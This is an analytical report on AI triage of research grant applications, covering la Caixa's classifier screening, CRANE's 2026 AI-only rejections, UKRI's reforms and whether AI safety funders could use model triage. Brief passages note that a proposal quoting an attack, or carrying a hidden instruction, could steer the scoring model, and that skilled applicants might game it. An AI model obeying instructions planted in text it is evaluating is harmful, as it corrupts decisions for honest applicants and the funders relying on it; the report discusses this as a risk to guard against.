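For the 2023 round, the foundation divided past applications by score into a bottom class (below 5.54), a middle class (up to 6.19) and a top class. Three models each predict the class of a new application. The system proposes rejection only if all three put it in the bottom class, because the foundation would rather review a weak application than reject a good one. The foundation retrains the models every year and runs them on private servers.

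The foundation first checked its past reviews for bias, including by gender and geography, because a classifier reproduces the standards in its training data. The foundation found no evidence of systematic bias.

Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read every application that the system proposes to reject. If either reasonably doubts the rejection, the application goes to full review. The foundation sees this check as a legal requirement as well as a safeguard, because Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions made by software alone.

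### The trial in 2022

In 2022 la Caixa ran the system alongside its normal process without acting on the results, so every application the system would have rejected still got a full review. This appears to be the only real funding round with evidence of how such applications fared.

All three models flagged 116 of the 546 applications, and the checkers reinstated 30, which left 86 for rejection. One of those 86 won a grant. Newman-Griffis and colleagues call this a high level of accuracy, but only about one application in 20 succeeds, so even random rejections would usually be correct. If about 30 applications won that year, which is typical for the programme, rejecting 86 at random would have removed about five winners on average, and one or none about 4% of the time.

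The human checkers made mistakes too. The foundation also gave them 13 applications that none of the models had flagged, and told them that the pile included some unflagged ones. The checkers rejected one of the 13, which later won a grant.

Both lost winners were very different from the projects the programme usually funds. The one the models had flagged also got mixed reviews in the normal process, because some reviewers thought its impact would be too local. The foundation relies on the human check mainly to save unusual proposals that the models misjudge, but here two people who knew the programme well agreed with the models. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that experienced reviewers who read a proposal quickly may have the same blind spot as a model trained on their past scores.

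### What the reinstatements show

| Round | Applications | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the foundation's own paper and the 2025 figures from *Nature*'s report. In 2025, 638 applications went to full review and 34 won funding.

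In 2025 the checkers reinstated 46 applications, 38% of those the models had flagged, so they did not simply approve whatever the models proposed. However, one checker's doubt is enough to reinstate an application. If the two checkers judged independently, each would need to doubt only 21% of the flagged applications for 38% to be reinstated.

But the models weren't necessarily wrong about those 46 applications. A reasonable doubt about rejecting a proposal is much weaker than a judgement that it deserves money. In 2022 and 2023, the checkers reinstated 65 applications. Only one reached the interviews, and none won a grant. If they had been typical of the reviewed applications, about 11 would have reached the interviews. Most of the reinstated applications seem to have been weak, as the models had predicted. If the 46 from 2025 did as well as the average reviewed application, two or three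 of them won grants, but if they did only as well as the earlier 65, none did.

This result is better than the UK test of general models would suggest. If the models had agreed with reviewers only as well as Gemma 3 27B did, about 5 of the 65 would probably have reached the interviews. La Caixa's models had the advantages that they learned from the foundation's own reviewers, they worked in a single broad field and all three had to agree. The numbers are small, but they support training on past decisions when a funder has enough of them. The foundation could not extend the system to its innovation programme, which had too few past proposals and had changed the proposals' structure and the criteria too often.

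The reinstatements also do not show that the 76 rejections in 2025 were right, because nobody reviewed those applications in full. At the trial's rate of one winner in 86 rejections, the foundation would lose about one winner per round, a small loss next to 34 awards. But that rate is based on a single case, and the true rate could be several times higher. The foundation could keep checking the rate by sending a few randomly chosen rejections to full review each year.

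Without such a check, retraining could hide the system's mistakes. Rejected applications have no review scores, so Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to add them to the training data as examples of the bottom class. If the system rejected a good but unusual proposal, the models would then learn to reject similar ones. Newman-Griffis and colleagues explain that the system in a sense evaluates itself, because each rejection that two experts confirm counts as a "win". This measures agreement between people and models, and rejecting the lost winner in 2022 would have counted as a win too. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say human experts must curate these data, but the same experts confirmed the rejections.

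### How much work the system saves

Three experts review each application, so the 76 rejections in 2025 saved 228 reviews, or about 11% of the total. Checkers had to read 122 applications twice to make those rejections, so the time saved depends on how quick these 244 short readings were. Selection costs about 3% of the programme's funding, so cutting reviews by 11% could save at most about 0.3% of it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the foundation's main aim was to reduce reviewers' workload, not to save money, so that reviewers could evaluate the remaining applications better.

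The foundation could probably cut more applications. In the trial, 160 applications were flagged by at least two models and 216 by at least one. In 2023, among the applications that only one or two models had flagged, just one reached the interviews, and it did not win. A looser rule would have saved more reviews and apparently lost few strong applications, but it would have relied more heavily on the checkers, and the trial gives some reason to doubt them.

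The share of applications that all three models flagged fell from 21% in 2022 to 17% in 2025. Applicants polishing their text with chatbots could have caused the fall, but so could the yearly retraining of the models and changes to the class boundaries.

### Objections from the foundation's own reviewers

After the trial, the foundation showed the checkers the results and asked for their views. The checkers worried that the models had learned from a small group of reviewers who returned every year and would reproduce that group's preferences. The foundation's answer is to draw on a larger pool of reviewers and rotate it more often.

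The checkers also said that knowing an algorithm had already discarded a proposal might influence them, and they discussed not being told. The foundation refused. It argues that the check would become as much work as a full review if the checkers didn't know which proposals were candidates for rejection. It also argues that they have good reason to overrule the models, because passing a weak proposal does much less harm than losing a good one. That is true for the foundation, but the models' suggestions can still influence the checkers. The foundation could have kept mixing in unflagged proposals, as it did in the trial. Thirteen extra proposals add little work, and in 2022 they exposed an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

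Many checkers doubted that so few rejections were worth the effort, and some suggested a lottery among the applications that pass the initial screening. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching review were still immature and that a lottery could not guarantee outstanding projects. It also rejected a lottery after peer review because the interviews change the ranking so much. In 2020, an applicant's rank moved by an average of 3.8 places out of 12 between the reviewers' scores and the interviews. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the interviews, but it also shows how uncertain the reviewers' scores are, which the models learn to predict.

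Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think the system's main limitation is that it gives no explanations. They developed a method that runs the models on each section of a proposal separately, and again on the full text with one section missing. In one example, the model's score rose when they removed the section on ethical and social issues. An applicant given this feedback might conclude that they should leave out the ethics section, so the results are better evidence of how the model scores proposals than of the quality of the research.

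The authors' greatest concern is the lack of an appeal. In 2024, rejected applicants could not contest the decision or resubmit the proposal after feedback. The foundation didn't allow appeals against its ordinary peer review or eligibility checks either. But the authors argue that triage by a model needs an appeal, because the checkers read each proposal only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. Applicants are told about the screening and, according to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, can opt out.

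### CRANE's 2026 round

CRANE is a network that EPSRC, UKRI's engineering council, funds for five years to strengthen cybersecurity research in the UK. In June 2026 it invited its members to propose pilot projects of up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to give out, enough for about a dozen projects at the maximum of £50,000 each. The deadline was 31 July and the panel was to meet in the first half of September, which left about six weeks for the reviews.

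CRANE (2026) told applicants in its full call document that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The call's summary page, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, did not mention AI in the assessment.

On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications before a person saw them. This was the main call of CRANE's first phase, so CRANE had no archive of earlier rounds on which to train a classifier. The tool was therefore probably a general language model with a prompt.

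The critics have a strong case based on the call document, which promised that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, including research quality, deliverability and value for money. It also made the panel responsible for identifying applications that were "not fundable", but a model did this for half the applicants. Their proposals had no reviewer, so the promise that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews meant little to them.

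The phrase "initial assessment" more naturally suggests a tool that helps reviewers, though CRANE could point out that it might include rejecting weak proposals, and that the panel still ranked everything that remained. Few applicants would have expected it to mean that nobody might read their proposals, or that as many as half would be rejected at this stage. Based on the UK figures, a general model that rejects half the proposals without a human check would reject about 24% of the best tenth.

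The cut was even riskier because CRANE had asked for proposals on protecting AI systems from manipulation and keeping meaningful human control over them. If CRANE's tool shared the bias that *LLM-REVal* found against papers about AI's limitations, it would have penalised some of the work the call requested. A proposal about attacks on language models may also quote an attack as an example, and the model scoring the proposal could follow the instructions in it.

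The network also promised in the call document that any use of AI would respect CRANE's confidentiality obligations, and that it would share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. Running the model on the network's own machines would be consistent with this promise. Sending the text to an outside company would be much harder to defend, even if the company stored nothing, because the company would be in neither group. A leak could also do unusual harm, because security researchers are more likely than most applicants to describe weaknesses in real systems.

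On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to reassessing every application, including those it had not rejected. That is fairer than reassessing only the rejected half, because all applications then go through the same process, but it also loses whatever time the model had saved. CRANE had promised decisions by 11 September for projects starting between October and December. In early December, its *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no result of the reassessment.

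### What the reassessment could reveal

The reassessment could provide a full human review of every proposal that a model rejected, which la Caixa's live rounds lack. About half the eventual winners should come from the rejected half if the model's choices were no better than chance, and about a third if it was as good as Gemma 3 27B in the UK test.

However, 12 winners are too few to settle the question. A tool that rejected half the proposals at random would reject a third or fewer of the winners about one time in five. CRANE would learn more by publishing the reviewers' scores for all the applications, which would show how far the two halves differ on average and how many of the best-scored proposals the model had rejected.

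The comparison is also fair only if the new reviewers do not know which proposals the AI rejected. Reviewers who know might defer to the AI's decision or, after such a public row, go out of their way to overturn it.

### The two rounds compared

| | La Caixa | CRANE |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Three classifiers trained on the funder's past applications and scores | Probably a general model with a prompt |
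| Test before use | Parallel run on a full round | None mentioned in the call document |
| Share rejected | 13% in 2023, 11% in 2025 | About half |
| Human check before rejection | Two experts, either of whom can reinstate | None |
| Notice to applicants | Told about the screening, with a right to opt out | Told that AI tools might be used in initial assessment |
| Appeal | None in 2024 | None in the call document, but a full reassessment after protests |

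The two rounds differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in outcome to any one of them. The human check probably mattered most to applicants, since the criticism of CRANE centred on rejection without a human reader. Applying la Caixa's check to CRANE's cut would have required as many short readings as there were applications, because half the pool was rejected and each rejected proposal would have needed two readers.

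The check might also have caught fewer good proposals than expected, because checking works best on a small pile. When a model has rejected half the pool, a checker must find the good proposals among many average ones, which is much harder than confirming that a proposal is clearly immature. La Caixa's checkers have the easier task, because they review only proposals that three models all classed as weak.

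CRANE may also have had a legal problem. It committed in its call document to handling personal data in line with the GDPR, which la Caixa reads as ruling out rejection by software alone. But Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and it is arguable whether losing a £50,000 pilot grant has such an effect.

### UKRI's eight measures

CRANE's round was awkward for UKRI, which funds the network through EPSRC and was planning a much more cautious approach. UKRI wants to halve its processing times by 2031, with a 90-day turnaround for proposals on topics that applicants choose themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to help it meet these targets, starting in October.

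Only one of the eight involves AI in assessment. It begins with a retrospective trial, in which UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed team that runs experiments on research funding, will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions that people made. The other measures are:

- limits on the number of applications to selected competitions where UKRI expects high demand;
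- larger and longer awards for research on government priorities;
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess proposals;
- interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards;
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants to a competition review one another's proposals;
- a test of initial triage by UKRI staff, who can desk-reject proposals;
- a trial of scoring that gives explicit weights to several criteria, so that a competition's strategic aims count alongside excellence.

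UKRI also says that human judgement will remain central to funding decisions and that it will watch the effects on equality and diversity.

Thelwall and colleagues' test lacked the final funding decisions. In the retrospective trial, UKRI could use those decisions to count how many funded proposals a model would have rejected at each cutoff. But a trial on old proposals cannot show how applicants would change their writing if they knew a model would read it, so its result will be a best case.

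Several other projects will add evidence. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review* reported that UKRI was opening up data on as many as 2,000 proposals so that researchers could study AI in grant review. KMi received about £200,000 for a one-year project on triage and other roles for language models, and aimed to produce a blueprint by October 2026.

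Staff triage is the natural alternative to model triage, because it saves reviewers the same work. UKRI is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. Its staff are accountable, can explain a rejection and are harder for applicants to game through repeated practice runs, but they cost more per proposal and aren't specialists in every field. Neither la Caixa nor CRANE compared its models with staff. UKRI could make that comparison at little expense by having staff and a model sort the same old proposals, then checking each against the decisions that followed.

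Limits on applications are also a form of triage, carried out by universities. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026), an article for the news service Research Agenda, describes a doctoral training competition in which each organisation could lead only one application. A UKRI-commissioned review of peer review warned that such limits move the burden to universities, which may be less experienced at choosing and may pick worse proposals. A university could also use a language model for its internal selection, probably without the funder ever knowing. Applicants would then face the same risks as CRANE's applicants, with less chance that anyone would find out.

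These measures can do little about the shortage of money. Chemistry World reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years, while the number of grants halved. Together, these changes imply that an application's chance of success fell by more than 70%, with the fall in grants contributing about as much as the rise in applications. Salmon also attributes the pressure partly to tighter finances. Faster triage would save reviewers' time and give applicants an earlier answer, but it would not change the success rate.

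### Rules at other funders

Most published rules on AI in grant review cover what individual reviewers may do. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the NIH and the Australian Research Council prohibit reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews, citing factual errors, breaches of confidentiality and bias. A joint policy group of UK research funders also excluded generative AI from peer review, but allowed it elsewhere if people acknowledge using it.

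These bans do not settle whether a funder may run a model itself, so a funder with such a ban could do what CRANE did and still follow its own rules. By running the model on its own servers, a funder can avoid the breach of confidentiality that occurs when a reviewer pastes a proposal into a public chatbot. The objections about errors and bias still apply, and more strongly, because the funder's model can affect every application in a round instead of the few that one reviewer handles.

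The Research Council of Finland forbids staff, decision-makers and reviewers to enter application material into generative AI tools, according to a 2026 comparison of funders' practices by the consultancy Technopolis Group. The council says that its own machine-learning tools support analysis but do not review applications or make funding decisions. Technopolis Group also cites the European Research Council's position that reviewers must not delegate evaluation to AI.

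Funders more often use AI to find reviewers than to reject proposals. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list the national science funders of China, Russia, Canada and Norway among those that use automated systems to find reviewers. A poor match can lead to a bad review, but the proposal still gets reviewed. In Russia, the software appears to choose reviewers without human involvement, partly to stop panel chairs from favouring particular people.

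Technopolis Group accepts the use of models to check documents or give a non-binding second opinion. It thinks that public funders should restrict or prohibit AI that scores, ranks or excludes proposals, and that human review should be mandatory for any triage used to exclude applicants. It also wants funders to record which tool and version they used, which part of the application it analysed, who was responsible and whether that person accepted the output. Such a record would help an applicant to challenge a rejection, but in a case like CRANE's there would have been no responsible reviewer to record.

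The same article reports that reviewers were about 20% more productive, with almost no false positives, when AI helped them check energy-efficiency reimbursement claims in Portugal. Checking a claim against fixed rules is much easier than judging research, so the result supports using AI to check eligibility and paperwork but is little evidence that it can triage proposals on quality.

Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University programme that funds research on social problems, has tried a more cautious design. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how the programme ran its normal selection cycle first, then showed AI reports to the decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. No applicant lost a human reading, and the programme could see where the reports changed the decision-makers' minds. The design saves no reviewing time in the round where a funder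 tries it. A funder has to go through at least one round without that saving, as la Caixa did in 2022, to learn whether a model is good enough to save time later.

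## Whether model triage could relieve alignment funders

A few private funders provide much of the money for alignment research. They also fund work on AI policy and security, which together with alignment is called AI safety. Most of them rely less on outside reviewers than UKRI does and more on their own grantmakers, who find projects, investigate them and recommend grants. If these grantmakers spend much of their time on applications that don't lead to grants, a model that removed the weakest ones could help them.

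### How short of grantmakers the field is

Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. The money they direct is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and it describes staff time as the main limit on its growth.

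Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, made the same case in May on behalf of Coefficient Giving's AI teams. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient had also closed a call for proposals on AI governance so that staff could spend more time creating new projects. It says on the call's page that it will probably open similar calls but hasn't decided when.

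Both accounts come from an organisation that is recruiting, and commenters on Muehlhauser's post disputed that grantmaker time is short. One, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient needed more staff to fund them. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want other donors, may fall below Coefficient's bar for impact or may be waiting for staff to investigate them. Only the last reason is a shortage of grantmaker time.

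Another commenter divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which seemed too few to keep a grantmaker busy. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio isn't very informative, because much of the job is bringing new people into the field. This is a fair reply, but it means the shortage is mostly of people who can do that recruiting, which a model that reads applications can't do for them.

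### How much of the work is reading applications

Muehlhauser divides Coefficient's AI grants into proposals that applicants send in, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations that its staff help create. To create an organisation, staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help with the launch. This takes far more staff time per dollar than handling proposals or renewals. Muehlhauser expected the new hires on one team to spend most of their time on this work and on strategy.

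Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for public grant proposals, can be used to estimate how much money passes through open applications. The table adds up its figures for 13 funders. The figures are partly guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The staff numbers include operations staff but not part-time evaluators.

| Funders | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff |
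|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, which has some open calls | $1,000 million | 75 |
| Six other funders that take no general applications | $710 million | 47 |
| Six funders that take general applications | $142 million | 18 |

The funders that take general applications expect to give about 8% of the total. The share that starts with an application is higher, because some other funders run occasional calls. But Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, the Astralis Foundation doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic Ventures doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives.

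Triage can free only a small part of grantmakers' time. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 grantmakers spend a fifth of their time on first readings of applications. A model that screened out the lowest-ranked fifth of applications would free 4% of their total time, equal to two people's work. Screening out half would free 10%, or five people's work.

First readings may not be the main bottleneck, even where applications matter most. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and not specific to alignment, received 654 applications and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that the programme turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them. A model that removed weak applications would help with this only by freeing time for deeper evaluation. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender for the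 Survival and Flourishing Fund, criticises the fund's very long application form, which could be shortened without a model, and the five months between deadline and decision.

Coefficient has saved time in other ways. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. These changes can speed up every grant, including large ones made without an application, though shorter investigations presumably catch fewer problems.

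Triage would be more useful if the alternative were no call at all. A model that cut half the applications would lose perhaps a quarter of the best ones, but a closed call loses all of them except those that staff find in other ways. If triage let Coefficient reopen its governance call, applicants would be better off even with a poor model. But staff would still have to investigate the applications that survived, and they closed the call because they wanted to spend that time on something else.

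### What these funders already automate

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It says it automatically filters out submissions that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, or that its systems flag as AI-generated. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it may stop accepting them if too many arrive.

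Screening submissions by topic and authorship is desk rejection by software, though it doesn't judge quality. Filtering by topic is fairly simple, and staff could easily check the mistakes. Filtering by authorship is riskier, because detectors sometimes mistake human writing for a model's. If people wrote 600 of 1,000 submissions and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of those, 12 founders would be rejected, and some would never learn why. The damage is smaller than in an ordinary call, because Coefficient Giving expects many of its best leads to come from other sources, such as its own outreach.

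The authorship filter would also work against a model that scored quality, because model reviewers may favour machine-written proposals, as they did in the Tokyo physics experiment. A funder that used both tools would remove the most obviously machine-written applications and then favour any that got through. This would help applicants who had a model write the draft and then edited it just enough to pass the detector.

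Manifund's founder advises grantmaking.ai, a public funding database. Its launch post, *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (2026), describes AI triage of applications as something its builders imagine for the future. In the comments, the team lists gaming of the platform as a possible downside. The database's first grant round, announced in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), had three named human reviewers and offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

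According to Manifund, the round received 581 applications and screened out 143 of them. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 won funding. Manifund doesn't report whether people or software did the screening. The average grant was about $30,000, so funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million, but the round had only $1 million. If an endorsement meant that a reviewer would have funded the project, the round had more good applications than it could fund. However, a commenter on the round's announcement described the wider field as having plenty of money and too few great applicants.

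Some tools try to judge the projects themselves. FutureSearch, a company whose AI system makes forecasts, tested it on 18 organisations raising money for AI safety work. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* explains that the company chose a public sign of influence for each organisation, such as two congressional hearings or government publications citing its findings. The system then estimated the probability of that outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested sum or all of it. For ControlAI, which lobbies members of parliament, the estimate rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with the full $1 million.

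The 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per organisation. The system ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages for each proposal, more than a grantmaker could do in half an hour. FutureSearch reports that it also caught an outdated fundraiser. Timaeus, one of the 18 organisations, had merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient had recently given $160 million, so a donation to the old fundraiser would add little. Checks like this save funders time without having the model reject anyone.

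A system that searches for evidence is harder to game than one that reads only the application, because applicants control just part of the public record. But it still has to judge how reliable its sources are. When FutureSearch gave the ControlAI question to an ordinary Claude Code agent, the agent took the group's own count of its supporters at face value. It also treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent, although the evaluation disclosed overlap between its authors and ControlAI's staff.

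The ordinary agent gave all three organisations higher baseline probabilities than FutureSearch's system did (55% against 39%, 25% against 21%, and 28% against 11%). For the third, the ordinary agent found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system missed. FutureSearch reports that its system beats off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but nobody will know which was closer for these three organisations until the end of 2028.

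A forecast of influence is also a poor way to rank alignment research. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't suit its chosen kind of outcome, such as community spaces and awareness campaigns. Most of its explanations focus on whether official bodies or AI companies will publicly credit the work. It gave a centre for AI journalism a 78% chance of influence without a donation, and two independent alignment theorists 21% and 22%. These numbers reflect how readily outsiders cite each kind of work, and FutureSearch warns that its ordering does not show which projects are worthier. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) calls AIs "superhuman at forecasting", but even a perfect forecast of citations would not identify the best theory.

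Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together, relies on human evaluators rather than models, on the grounds that few signs reliably separate good grants from bad ones and even fewer are hard to game. It pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. The first round was expected to grant about $45 million and had 15 confirmed evaluators, so each would earn up to $60,000 on average. SFF also spreads the work among about 40 people, who can each approve small, fast grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Part-time evaluators cost far more than a model, but they can also recommend projects that never applied.

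### Whether a model would know what to look for

The model in the UK test received the funder's published criteria and a description of every grade. Critics argue that AI safety funders have nothing comparable for AI governance work. They say grantmakers judge applications informally, without a scoring rubric, so applicants don't know what to aim for and nobody can check whether decisions follow the funder's stated goals. If the critics are right, a model would have no agreed standard to apply.

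The criticism is partly out of date. Coefficient Giving's call for technical research came with a separate page that specifies what it wants in each research area. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call worth about $10 million, has a section on what the foundation looks for in applicants and applications. But guidance on what to propose isn't necessarily a scoring scale. A model would also need information on, for example, how far a strong team makes up for a vague plan.

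Some of what funders want is hard to write down. One of the grantmaking.ai reviewers asked for "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. A funder could copy that phrase into a prompt, but two people would probably disagree about which ideas qualify, and nobody knows whether a model would agree with either of them. A written rubric would still help the funder's own grantmakers compare their judgements, but publishing it would also help applicants rehearse with a model, as they could with UKRI's criteria.

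### What makes alignment proposals different

A funder needs past decisions to test whether a model agrees with its grantmakers. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, but because it found most projects itself, it probably has few rejected applications that resemble new ones. La Caixa could not extend its system to a programme that had too few past proposals and changing criteria, and alignment funders may have both problems.

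Alignment funders' priorities can also shift within a single round. SFF expected its 2026 Freedom Track, one of three parts of its main round, to distribute $2 million to $4 million. According to Manifund, SFF recommended $31 million for that track. A second donor joined that year, which may explain some of the difference. A model trained on earlier rounds would have had little chance of predicting the larger total.

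The grantmaking.ai round could provide a first test. Its applications are mostly public, so researchers could run any model on them without breaching confidentiality, then count how many of the 91 endorsed projects each cut would remove. If a cut removed 11% of them, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to rule out a very bad model. But reviewers could see one another's comments, so their endorsements may partly reflect whoever commented first. The results have been public since the summer, so a newer model might have seen them in training.

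A rubric for research quality would also fail to measure potential harm. Some AI safety projects might make matters worse, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, and could still score well on originality and feasibility. SFF consults a panel of outside organisations about grants whose balance of good and bad effects is in dispute, and in 2026 it asked the panel to consider 30 to 35 proposed grants. Experts disagree about the effects of these disputed projects, so a model has no settled answer to learn.

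Triage may also do more harm in alignment than in other fields because alignment depends on unusual ideas. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes two projects on AI news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other studies a small language that has no dataset and no agreed measure of success. A panel could reasonably call the first more feasible, but if it does so every time, the lack of earlier research will keep the small language poorly studied. The example isn't about alignment, but new approaches to alignment often lack established datasets and measures too. A model that rewards feasibility as readily as a panel does would do so for every application.

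Applications in this field are often short. Project Tailwind asks founders for their track record, capabilities and vision. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants, has a 15-minute application, approximately. A model would have little research plan to assess, and much of the decision depends on the applicant. Giving the model names and employers would help it judge the team, but would also expose the decision to the bias towards prestigious institutions that researchers found when models reviewed papers.

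Applicants may also be unusually good at steering models. Some alignment researchers work as red-teamers, testing models by trying to make them misbehave, and Project Tailwind lists red-teaming among the backgrounds it wants. No study has tested whether such applicants would game a funder's model, and getting caught could end a career in a small field where people know one another. But if even a few did, and the model had to reject a fixed share of proposals, honest applicants would be rejected in their place.

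Another problem is that the companies whose models a funder might use are often the subject of the research. Muehlhauser lists a credible scorecard of AI companies among the projects that Coefficient wants someone to start. A model made by one of those companies might review the application. Published tests don't show whether models mark down criticism of their own makers, though *LLM-REVal* found low scores for papers about the limitations of AI models in general. A funder could check by giving a model the same proposal several times with only the company's name changed.

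Confidentiality may matter more than bias. An application can describe an investigation before it begins, and sending it to an outside company's model would reveal the plan to that company if it kept the text. Some funders already have strict policies to stay independent of AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity. A funder with such a policy could reasonably apply it to its choice of model too. Running an open-weight model on the funder's own computers would keep the text private, though a company would still have made the model.

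### A call with 1,000 applications

Suppose a call receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them fundable, and a grantmaker needs 30 minutes to read each application. Reading them all takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Suppose also that the model ranks the applications as well as Gemma 3 27B ranked UK proposals, and that the 100 fundable applications are the ones experts would rate highest. Nobody has tested whether these last two assumptions hold for alignment applications. The last column shows how many hours each further cut saves per additional fundable application lost.

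| Share cut by the model | Hours saved | Fundable applications lost | Hours saved per additional one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 50 | 2 | 26 |
| Lowest 20% | 100 | 5 or 6 | 14 |
| Lowest 30% | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest 50% | 250 | 24 | 7 |

Each further cut loses more fundable applications, because the model ranks applications near the middle least reliably. Whether saving 14 hours is worth losing one fundable application depends partly on the size of the grant. Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million in a grantmaker's first year comes to about $15,000 per working hour, so 100 saved hours would correspond to $1.5 million in other grants, compared with about $160,000 for five or six grants of $30,000, the average in the grantmaking.ai round. For small grants the cut looks worthwhile, provided that grantmakers use the hours as productively as Muehlhauser expects.

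Project Tailwind's grants range from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so losing five or six fundable founders could easily outweigh the saving. This comparison is crude, partly because Muehlhauser's figure comes from a recruitment post. Money that one applicant doesn't get can also go to another, so the loss is the difference in value between the two projects.

The best application is less likely to be screened out than the average fundable one. Under the same assumptions, the model would place the best of the 1,000 in its lowest fifth about 1% of the time and in its lowest half about 9% of the time. This is reassuring if a few outstanding grants account for most of a funder's impact and the model is not biased against that kind of project.

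A human check like la Caixa's would use up some of the saved time. If two people each spent five minutes on each of the 200 rejected applications, they would need about 33 hours in total, leaving a saving of 67 hours. They would probably find some of the five or six fundable applications, though in five minutes they may show the same preference for conventional work as the model.

### Using the model only to order the queue

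Several alignment funders accept applications year-round, so they could use a model to rank applications for grantmakers to read, without using it to reject any. Total reading time stays at 500 hours, but grantmakers find the fundable applications sooner. After 100 hours they would have read about 43 of the 100 fundable ones, compared with 20 if they read in order of arrival. After 250 hours they would have read 76 instead of 50.

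Suppose all 1,000 applications are waiting, grantmakers read for 25 hours a week, and the model only sets the reading order. The queue would take 20 weeks to clear. Fundable applicants would wait about 6 weeks on average for a first reading instead of 10, and everyone else would wait less than half a week longer on average. An applicant whom the model underrates would get a late answer instead of none. A hidden instruction or a polished draft would get an application read earlier, but would not keep another from being read.

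The benefit disappears when every application arrives by a single deadline and the funder announces all its decisions together. If grantmakers award money as they read and the budget runs out after 800 applications, ordering also has the same effect as rejecting the last 200. Readers who know the order may judge the later applications less charitably, so the funder should mix a few high-ranked ones in among them, as with checks on rejections.

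Ordering applications also lets a funder see what it would lose by cutting the lowest-ranked ones. Grantmakers would find a fundable application about every 2.3 hours in the first fifth of the queue and about every 19 hours in the last fifth. After a few rounds, a funder could use its own figures, rather than a calculation from UK proposals, to decide whether the last 100 hours of review were worthwhile.

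### Checking a sample of the rejections

A funder that uses a model to reject applications can estimate how many fundable ones it loses by having grantmakers read a random sample of the rejections. If a share p of the rejected applications is fundable, the chance that a sample of n contains none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if grantmakers find nothing fundable among n sampled rejections, the funder can be 95% confident that the fundable share of all rejected applications is below about 3/n.

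The table applies this to the 200 applications that the model rejected in the example. It assumes that the sample contained nothing fundable.

| Rejections read | Reading time | Upper limit on the fundable share | Upper limit among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 hours | 10% | 20 |
| 60 | 30 hours | 5% | 10 |
| 100 | 50 hours | 3% | 6 |

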